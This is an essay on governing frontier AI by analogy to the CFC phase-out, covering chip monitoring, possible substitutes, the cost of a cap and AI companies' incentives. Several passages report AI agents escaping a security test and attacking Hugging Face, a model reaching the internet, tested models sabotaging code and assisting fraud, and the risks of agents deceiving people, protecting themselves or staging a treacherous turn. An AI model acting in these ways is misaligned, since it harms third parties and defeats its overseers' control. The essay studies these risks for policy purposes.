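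Chinese production matters more to a regulator because it lies outside the reach of the United States and its allies. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, increased its revenue by 20% in a single quarter and reached 5.4% of the market, just behind Samsung. But TrendForce attributes that growth to chips for PCs and supporting parts for AI servers, and does not mention frontier AI processors. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60% and that Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, but still places those companies five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD.

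Other judgements of China's progress vary widely. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key equipment, and another that its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The two assessments may be compatible, since a country can design a good chip without having the machines to make it cheaply in large numbers.

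Limits on supply may speed up Chinese progress. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because they push the rival country to invent its own technology. This kind of induced innovation helped the ozone treaty, because companies that could no longer sell CFCs looked for harmless substitutes. But a country that can't buy chips looks for a way to make the same chips, and it will spend more on that effort as the controls get stricter.

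Developers may also come to need less concentrated computing. Most monitoring plans assume that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over the ordinary internet. The machines that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with frontier training. Belfield concedes that the case for governing AI through compute would be much weaker if it did, or if algorithms improved a great deal.

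### What inspectors could check now

Ansari groups 20 hardware-based ways of governing AI by how close they are to being ready for use. Some fall into more than one group, because a version that works with honest companies may fail against dishonest ones.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections of data centres, cutting off cloud customers |
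| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that checks where a chip is |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

The location check is a good example of what engineers could soon add. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

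300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Several dozen servers could cover the places that matter, and Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set them up and run them for several years.

Nearly everything in the first row works best when companies cooperate or a government has power over them. Those measures might be enough for a national law like the American permits for CFCs. A treaty between rivals needs more, because neither side will trust the other's claims, and the tools that would help most are in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Over those five and a half to eight years, Chinese factories and better algorithms could weaken the concentration that would let governments insist on the new chips.

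These chips may not need perfect security. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly attack the software, which is the easiest part to protect. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could not do this to tens of thousands of chips. Ansari therefore suggests making chips that show when they have been tampered with, so that inspectors can detect it afterwards, much as international nuclear inspectors do. It is harder to guard against a state that hides a flaw in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

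The ozone treaty managed with less verification than this, since governments reported their own figures in confidence. But illegal CFC-11 also showed up in air measurements, a check that nobody had designed. Training a model leaves no such trace. Power use and heat can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is running AI or weather forecasts.

Accounting is the nearest equivalent. The number of chips made, minus the number scrapped, should equal the number inspectors find. Epoch AI's public estimates are too rough for this, because most have a margin of error of about 50% either way. The manufacturers' own records would be far better. Ordering TSMC, Nvidia and a few others to report, as EPA did with CFC companies, would cover most of the world's AI chips. It would not cover chips from Chinese factories, and the accounting could show that 29,000 chips were missing but not where they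 were.

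## Whether frontier AI has a substitute and what limits would cost

A government that could find every large cluster of AI chips would still have to decide how much to forbid. The few companies that made methyl bromide were also easy to find, but governments let some growers keep using it for years because nothing else worked as well. Strict limits on frontier AI could also be hard to impose if its users have no good substitute.

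A substitute has to give users most of the service without the danger. With refrigerants, chemists could separate the two by taking chlorine out of the molecule. In AI, the service and the danger often come from the same ability. Grey and Segerie point out that a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief break in.

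What counts as a substitute also depends on which danger a government has in mind. If it fears criminals, it needs a model that won't help them. If it fears systems that escape human control, it needs one that doesn't pursue goals of its own. If it fears mass unemployment, there may be no substitute even in principle, because any system that did the work equally well would put the same people out of a job.

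### Four candidates

The four meanings of "available" that applied to CFC substitutes also give a rough idea of how far along the candidates for AI are.

| Candidate | Known method | Shown to be safe | Made at scale | Fitted to users' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models, held at today's level | Yes | No, though people know their risks better than those of successors | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow systems for single tasks | For many tasks | Depends on the task | For some tasks | For some tasks |
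| Bengio's "Scientist AI" | Only as a proposed design | No | No | No |
| Frontier models with better safety training | For some dangers | No | Yes | Yes |

**Existing models.** Users would find it easiest to keep the models they have, but it is hard to tell how much they would miss newer ones. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus that the company published in October before selling shares to the public, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. The older models may still have been useful, since customers tend to switch when something better appears at a similar price. Many would presumably have kept using them if nothing better had appeared.

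Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, offers a better test. Open models handled more than half of its text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If both figures describe the same month, customers paid Anthropic nearly twice as much, or more, for the same amount of text as they paid other providers on average. They seem willing to use cheaper models for much of their work but to pay considerably more for the best one when quality matters.

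Existing models are not safe, however. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets in September 2025. The company also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). On nine months' revenue of about $33 billion, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Holding models at today's level would leave these harms in place, so it is a substitute only for people who worry mainly about what the next models will be able to do.

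A narrow AI system does one job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins. An office that now uses one model to draft letters, check contracts and write software would need several narrow systems to replace it, much as growers needed several methods to replace methyl bromide. For many jobs, nobody has built a narrow system yet.

The market is also moving toward general models for routine work. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a general model for repetitive jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026)). With general models that cheap, few companies will pay to develop a separate system for invoices.

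Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had made a drug-design program seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Narrow systems avoid the danger of a system that can do everything, but someone still has to check what each one does.

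Large AI companies increasingly build agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that agents are dangerous because they may deceive people or protect themselves in pursuit of goals nobody specified. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for its data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer was.

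Scientists could use such a system in their research, including research on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent did anything, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent could go ahead only if

P(harm | action) < limit

The limit has to be extremely low. If the world's agents took 100 million actions a day, each with just under a one-in-a-million chance of harm, they could still cause about 100 harmful events daily. In practice most actions would be far safer, but the system would still need accurate estimates for very rare events, which are the hardest to check.

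Bengio's paper offers a design for Scientist AI, which is therefore at an earlier stage than HFC-134a was in 1976, when DuPont already had the molecule. Users would also lose agents, the part of the service that is selling best. Claude Code, an agent, has driven much of Anthropic's growth, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems which only answer questions would lose out to agents, because people want the work done and because agents can learn from what they try. A non-agentic system might also be easy to turn into an agent, using a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step and carries out the answer.

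**Better safety training.** A more capable model that reliably refused to do harm would be a drop-in substitute, since customers could use it exactly as they use today's models. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, to detect misuse. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, and later sold the public a scaled-back version, Fable 5.

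Miotti doesn't think such measures will work for systems much more capable than people, and says no technical solution is in sight. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Miotti is campaigning for a ban, but Anthropic itself told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards were adequate, and that people might get around them or accidentally switch them off, according to NDTV Profit. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Anthropic's researchers have seen advanced systems sabotage code and assist fraud.

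A prospectus is difficult to interpret as evidence. Lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong in the risk section to protect the company from being sued, but the company is also trying to sell shares, which gives it a reason to understate the risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, thinks that it plays the danger down "quite a lot" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The test results are better evidence than the prospectus or his reading of it. They show that present training does not reliably prevent this behaviour, though not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

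### What frontier models are worth to their makers

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue and 0.5% of Hoechst's, whereas frontier AI is nearly the whole business of the companies that lead it. Even a good substitute might not have satisfied the chemical companies if CFCs had been most of what they sold.

| Company | Most recent quarter | Revenue | Share that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
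| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | "Substantially all" |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Nearly all |
| Nvidia | To 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | About 93% from data centres |

Anthropic's revenue figure comes from an amended version of its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Nvidia published its own results, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) summarises. American companies need a full audit only for their annual accounts, so both sets of figures are probably unaudited. OpenAI's figure is less well sourced still, because it comes from an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The same article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic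 have calculated revenue differently in the past.

More recent news about OpenAI is mixed. The Paypers cites an unnamed source who said the company's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, had reached $50 billion and should reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this revenue had not changed in two months, but doesn't give a source for the figure.

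Nvidia's 93% overstates its dependence on the frontier, because its customers use most AI chips to run finished models and some for other kinds of computing. A limit on training new models would leave that demand in place for a while. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position, since both could fall back on advertising. But Google also owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so a limit would affect Google in several ways at once.

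By the end of September, Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express. Spread over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, a third more than its annual sales at the latest quarter's pace. To cover the cost, annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Anthropic can cancel a contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). DuPont had to write off old plants when it gave up CFCs, but it had not committed to paying for a decade of new ones.

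Customers are becoming more dependent too. Those who were already paying Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much, even counting those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. If limits threatened the service, its users could lobby as effectively as CFC users once did.

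### Military value

Armed forces used CFCs only in supporting roles, such as cleaning circuit boards. How a rival's factory cleaned its electronics had no effect on how well American missiles worked.

Frontier AI is useful to an army largely because it may be better than the other side's. Miotti's essay quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. An agency can use such a model to find weaknesses in its own systems before an enemy does, or to find weaknesses in the enemy's. The Trump administration responded by setting up voluntary pre-release reviews of new models. It later barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both, at least temporarily.

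Existing models are therefore a poor substitute for frontier models if one country stops alone, since its rival may have something better next year. If both countries stop, neither falls behind, and today's models serve each about as well as before. The military objection applies mainly to limits that bind only one side or that nobody can verify.

Miotti argues in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, because no army could control it. That may be true of a system nobody can control. But governments may believe they can control it, and each step toward it could give them an advantage they understand.

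### Capping successors instead of banning the product

All this suggests that a ban on frontier AI would be extremely expensive, but few people propose one. Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and at a protest in November the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*). Under either proposal, people could keep using today's models and would lose only future improvements, whereas the phase-out of CFCs ended sales of the product itself.

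How much cheaper this is depends on how long it lasts. Suppose AI services are worth 100 today, and that their value would grow by half each year with new models but stay at 100 without them.

| Years from now | Value without limits, all lost under a ban | Value lost under a cap | Cap's cost as a share of the ban's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| 5 | 759 | 659 | 87% |
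| 10 | 5,767 | 5,667 | 98% |

A short pause costs far less than a ban, but a permanent cap eventually costs nearly as much. The example exaggerates the loss, because people would go on finding new uses for the models they had, and those models would probably get cheaper. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that the price of a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 to 50 cents between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, which is a halving every four or five months.

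For developers, the same price falls are a threat. A company escapes them by selling something newer, which a cap would prevent. Open models are only a few months behind, so they might catch up if the frontier stopped moving, and the leading models could become commodities, as CFC-12 was. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% price cut if usage kept growing at its present pace, but more of the money might go to the cheapest suppliers.

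Investors have also already paid for the improvements. After its first day of trading in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or 19 times its annual sales at the latest quarter's pace. A rough calculation shows how much of this depends on growth. Suppose sales stayed at $68 billion a year, the company kept 20% of that as profit, and investors paid 20 times its profits:

$68 billion × 0.20 × 20 ≈ $272 billion

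Adding about $213 billion for the cash it held in June and the money from its share sale gives $485 billion. The remaining $815 billion, over 60% of its value, depends on expected growth. Some of that growth could come from selling present models to more people, but Financial Express reports that, according to the prospectus, success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the plan is to use AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Coxon's ban would leave Anthropic's present products in place but forbid much of the future development its shareholders have paid for.

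Economists would count those losses as forgone gains, but the people who bear them will treat them as real losses. DuPont's shareholders stood to gain nothing comparable from better CFCs.

### Whether limits could lead to safer AI

Dugoua found that companies did most of their research on CFC substitutes after governments agreed on limits. A binding limit on AI might likewise give developers a reason to design safer systems.

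A ban on more capable AI models could create a large incentive for safety research. Suppose governments forbid such models until someone shows how to make them safe, and the first company to do so could earn $100 billion. Research costing $5 billion would then be worth funding if it had more than a 5% chance of success. Without the ban, the company could sell the more capable model anyway, and the research would earn it only the extra amount customers would pay for safety.

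Competition currently works against safety. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warns investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that take fewer. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. HFC-134a was at a similar disadvantage while customers could still buy cheap CFCs. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions.

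But chemists already knew the main replacements for CFCs, while no known method would make much more capable AI safe. Scientist AI is at best one proposal for finding such a method. If the chance of success in the example were 1%, the $5 billion would be a bad investment even with the rule in place.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because limits can also lead to unexpected solutions, such as a way to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning. But a manufacturer could easily check that method by testing whether the boards worked.

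AI developers have no test as good as that. A molecule's effect on rats doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, but an AI system might behave well in training and differently once it is in use and more capable, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn. If governments reward whatever passes a safety test, companies will work hard on passing it, and they could end up with models that pass without being safe. Limits would probably bring more investment in things developers already know how to do, such as better monitoring and stricter checks on customers. Those could reduce misuse considerably without making a much more capable system safe.

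### If the harm is larger than the value

A valuable product can still do more harm than good. EPA expected the 1987 limits to prevent deaths valued at about $164 for every dollar the limits cost, so the limits would have been justified even if they had cost a hundred times as much. On that reasoning, governments would have had good grounds to limit CFCs even without cheap substitutes, and the same may be true of AI.

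The calculation for AI comes out very differently depending on the harm one expects. A cap is worth its cost if

reduction in the chance of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the cap

Suppose a cap costs the world $10 trillion in forgone gains and each life is worth $3 million, the figure the EPA used in the 1980s.

| Harm the cap might prevent | Value of the lives | Reduction in its chance that would justify the cap |
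|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies (8 billion people) | $24,000 trillion | 0.04 percentage points |
| A tenth of humanity dies | $2,400 trillion | 0.4 percentage points |
| A million people die | $3 trillion | None would be enough |

A cap would be worth 20 times this cost to someone who thinks it would lower the risk of extinction by even one percentage point. But for someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is a million deaths, it would not be worth the cost even if it were certain to prevent them. The cost could also be higher than $10 trillion, and a cap might lead to deaths by delaying medical research that better AI could speed up. If others ignore the cap, it might not reduce the danger at all.

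Miotti points to warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates, leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Muppidi and Hirsch. These warnings show that informed people take the possibility seriously, but they aren't measurements, and Grey and Segerie note that people disagree about how much weight to give extreme risks relative to the harm AI already does. Estimates of the deaths from ozone loss also varied greatly, but the limits passed the test under every estimate.

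Governments promised to end CFCs only after instruments had recorded the damage, and there was still time to reverse it. Grey and Segerie observe that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. Such a catastrophe is the harm that would best justify a cap on AI, but recorded damage might come too late to help prevent it.

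## Whether AI firms would gain from limits

By the autumn of 1986 DuPont had four reasons to accept limits on CFCs: the chemicals earned it very little, new American rules looked likely, it hoped to profit from substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its European rivals. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. Their support may survive limits that cost them money if they have reasons like DuPont's, but otherwise it may last only while the limits cost them little.

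### What the companies have asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development worldwide and to verify that rivals had slowed. It argued that the "least cautious" companies could otherwise catch up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next week OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

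On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, who reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

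Four days earlier, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta had backed a letter from Nvidia supporting open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI could support both letters because neither required it to stop anything. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign Nvidia's letter, though the company said it had never advocated a ban on open models.

Meta's leaders disagreed. On the day its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He presented wide access to powerful AI as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling it.

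Amodei went further on 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the three steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards, which might include limits on training compute. Other countries would join later. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

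Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right." The next day Altman added that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for them.

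On 29 September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* says that in it they promised to "self-police". The companies met officials again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. None of the milestones the White House announced limits the size of the models they may train.

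Some of the proposals became more specific in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on limits on their models' abilities until researchers can monitor the models better (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous development, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

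### What they have given up

Pauses and delays are better evidence than essays, because they cost a company something.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its most capable models | A little over two weeks | Its agents had broken out of a test |
| OpenAI, September | Some frontier training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
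| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next flagship model | At least six weeks | It wanted stronger safeguards first |

OpenAI's August pause came after about 1,200 of its agents escaped a security test in July and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. During the September pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers would probably have to stop for a while, whatever it thought about pacing the industry.

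Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Six weeks is about a third of the four months by which the best closed models have led the best open ones, but smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. The company had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford to wait. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen the week before.

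All of these stoppages were temporary, and each company decided for itself when to start again. DuPont made a bigger commitment in 1988, when it announced that it would leave a whole line of business.

### How far DuPont's reasons apply

AI companies' sales are growing very fast, but the companies have lost a great deal of money, largely because they spend so much on computing and the next model. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion and OpenAI's expected loss this year at about $14 billion. These losses don't come from selling a commodity, as DuPont's poor margins on CFCs did. Those margins made a limit easier for DuPont to accept, whereas falling AI prices make developers more anxious to avoid one, because they need newer models to sell.

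The threat of national rules is a much closer match. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Several bills are already before Congress:

- The FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
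- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

President Trump opposes broad restrictions, and the Democrats can't override a veto alone. An override takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 and 56 seats. However, the administration made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June without a new law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

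AI companies want a federal law partly to avoid a different law in each state, much as DuPont preferred a treaty to rules for American companies alone. In both cases, the threat of a harsher rule makes a mild one attractive, but that does not mean the companies want strict limits.

Just as CFC producers could gain from selling replacement chemicals, an AI company could gain from a safety requirement it could meet before its rivals. Anthropic might expect this advantage because it has long presented itself as the safety-minded developer, but its own delay suggests that it does not yet have the safeguards it wants for its next model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the labs were stressing security dangers because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Even if he is right, those products depend on frontier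 models, so selling them gives a developer no reason to stop improving the models.

A national law would also bind competitors, which is one reason Amodei prefers it to voluntary promises. American competition law gives companies another reason to involve the government, because courts usually treat an agreement between competitors that only restricts output as illegal, however good its purpose. Holland & Knight point out that companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research while each set its own timetable. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks this legal worry is a pretext and told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended".

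Limits set by American law would not stop Chinese developers, so Amodei has backed three bills to tighten controls on exports of AI technology such as chips. The bills would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and Nvidia would bear much of the cost.

### Who gains from audits and who loses from a cap

An audit costs about the same whether the company is large or small. If complying with a new law cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual sales at their latest pace, but 4% of the sales of a company that sells $500 million a year. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If that figure is right, even this expense would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales.

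A cap on training compute most hurts the companies that planned to train the largest models. The table shows what each kind of company would probably gain or lose, based on what it sells.

| Kind of company | Examples | Audits and licences | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Affordable, and a possible barrier to rivals | Lose future products, but save money if everyone slows |
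| Followers | Cohere, arguably SpaceXAI | Expensive relative to sales | Gain time to catch up, as long as they are below the cap |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai | Could lose the right to publish, since nobody can recall a released model | Gain time at first, then stop at the same cap |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia | Little direct cost | Lose sales of chips for training |
| Cloud providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Little direct cost | Lose training business and some of the value of their shares in developers |

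Google belongs in two rows, and Microsoft has divided interests too. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to the AI Central newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, but it also sells computing to OpenAI's competitors. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control the frontier. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a much smaller developer, was more hostile and called the leaders' plan "a cartel by any other name".

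Even without a substitute to sell, the leading developers could profit from a cap because it would let them all spend less on training without losing ground to each other. Suppose two developers split a market worth 100 a year equally, and each spends 40 on training to keep up with the other. Each makes a profit of 50 − 40 = 10. If both cut their training spending to 20, each still has revenue of 50 and its profit rises to 30. If only one cuts, its revenue falls to 20 and it makes no profit, while the other makes 80 − 40 = 40.

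| What a developer earns | Other developer races | Other developer slows |
|---|---|---|
| If it races | 10 | 40 |
| If it slows | 0 | 30 |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that each lab earns more by racing, whatever its rivals do, yet all would earn more if they all slowed down. A cap would let them slow down together, and The American Conservative argues that the industry's leaders want one because it would save them money. In 1988, the FTC's economists similarly warned that limits on CFCs could raise producers' profits.

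But suppose a company outside the cap publishes an open model that is nearly as good. Prices fall, and the developers' market shrinks from 100 to 50. Each developer now earns 25 − 20 = 5, half what it earned while racing. A cap therefore raises the leaders' profits only if it also holds back the companies just behind them. Anthropic might not save much in any case, because it has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

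Nvidia and Meta have agreed to audits under the White House accord, although Nvidia would lose sales under a cap and Zuckerberg argues for wider access. Support for audits is very weak evidence of support for a cap, because an audited company can keep training larger models as long as it passes.

Pachocki's proposal comes closer to a cap. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better models have lower scores. Unlike a limit on computing operations, this one would not allow more capable models as training became more efficient. However, perplexity may miss abilities that a model gains in later training, such as carrying out long tasks, so Pachocki would combine it with other measurements. He has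 not named a starting limit or a date. OpenAI could lose a great deal if the limit were just beyond present models, but would lose nothing for now if it were far beyond them.

### Are the leaders trying to shut out competitors?

Critics accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, argues that Amodei asks for audits, which large companies can easily absorb, but leaves out product liability. Liability would grow with the harm a company's products caused, so Anthropic could not absorb it as easily. Townhall also objects that METR, the research group Amodei suggests as an evaluator, has links to Anthropic's investors. The American Conservative suspects that open-weight models are the real target.

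The proposals themselves would exempt most small companies.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, from operators that earned at least $500 million from them in a year |
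| Anthropic's framework | Developers of very large models that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |

The first of these thresholds comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Anthropic's from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up would have little to fear from rules like these until it became a serious competitor. The risk is greater for fast-growing companies. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay them, though the FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports on whether there are enough assessors.

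Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". This doesn't fit very well with the critics' theory that AI companies support regulation to raise their rivals' costs, since a company with that aim would ask for demanding audits.

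The draft also makes it difficult to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge of an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Such a law would protect developers from the government more than from each other. Bullock nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. The powers Amodei requested in November sound stronger than those in the draft.

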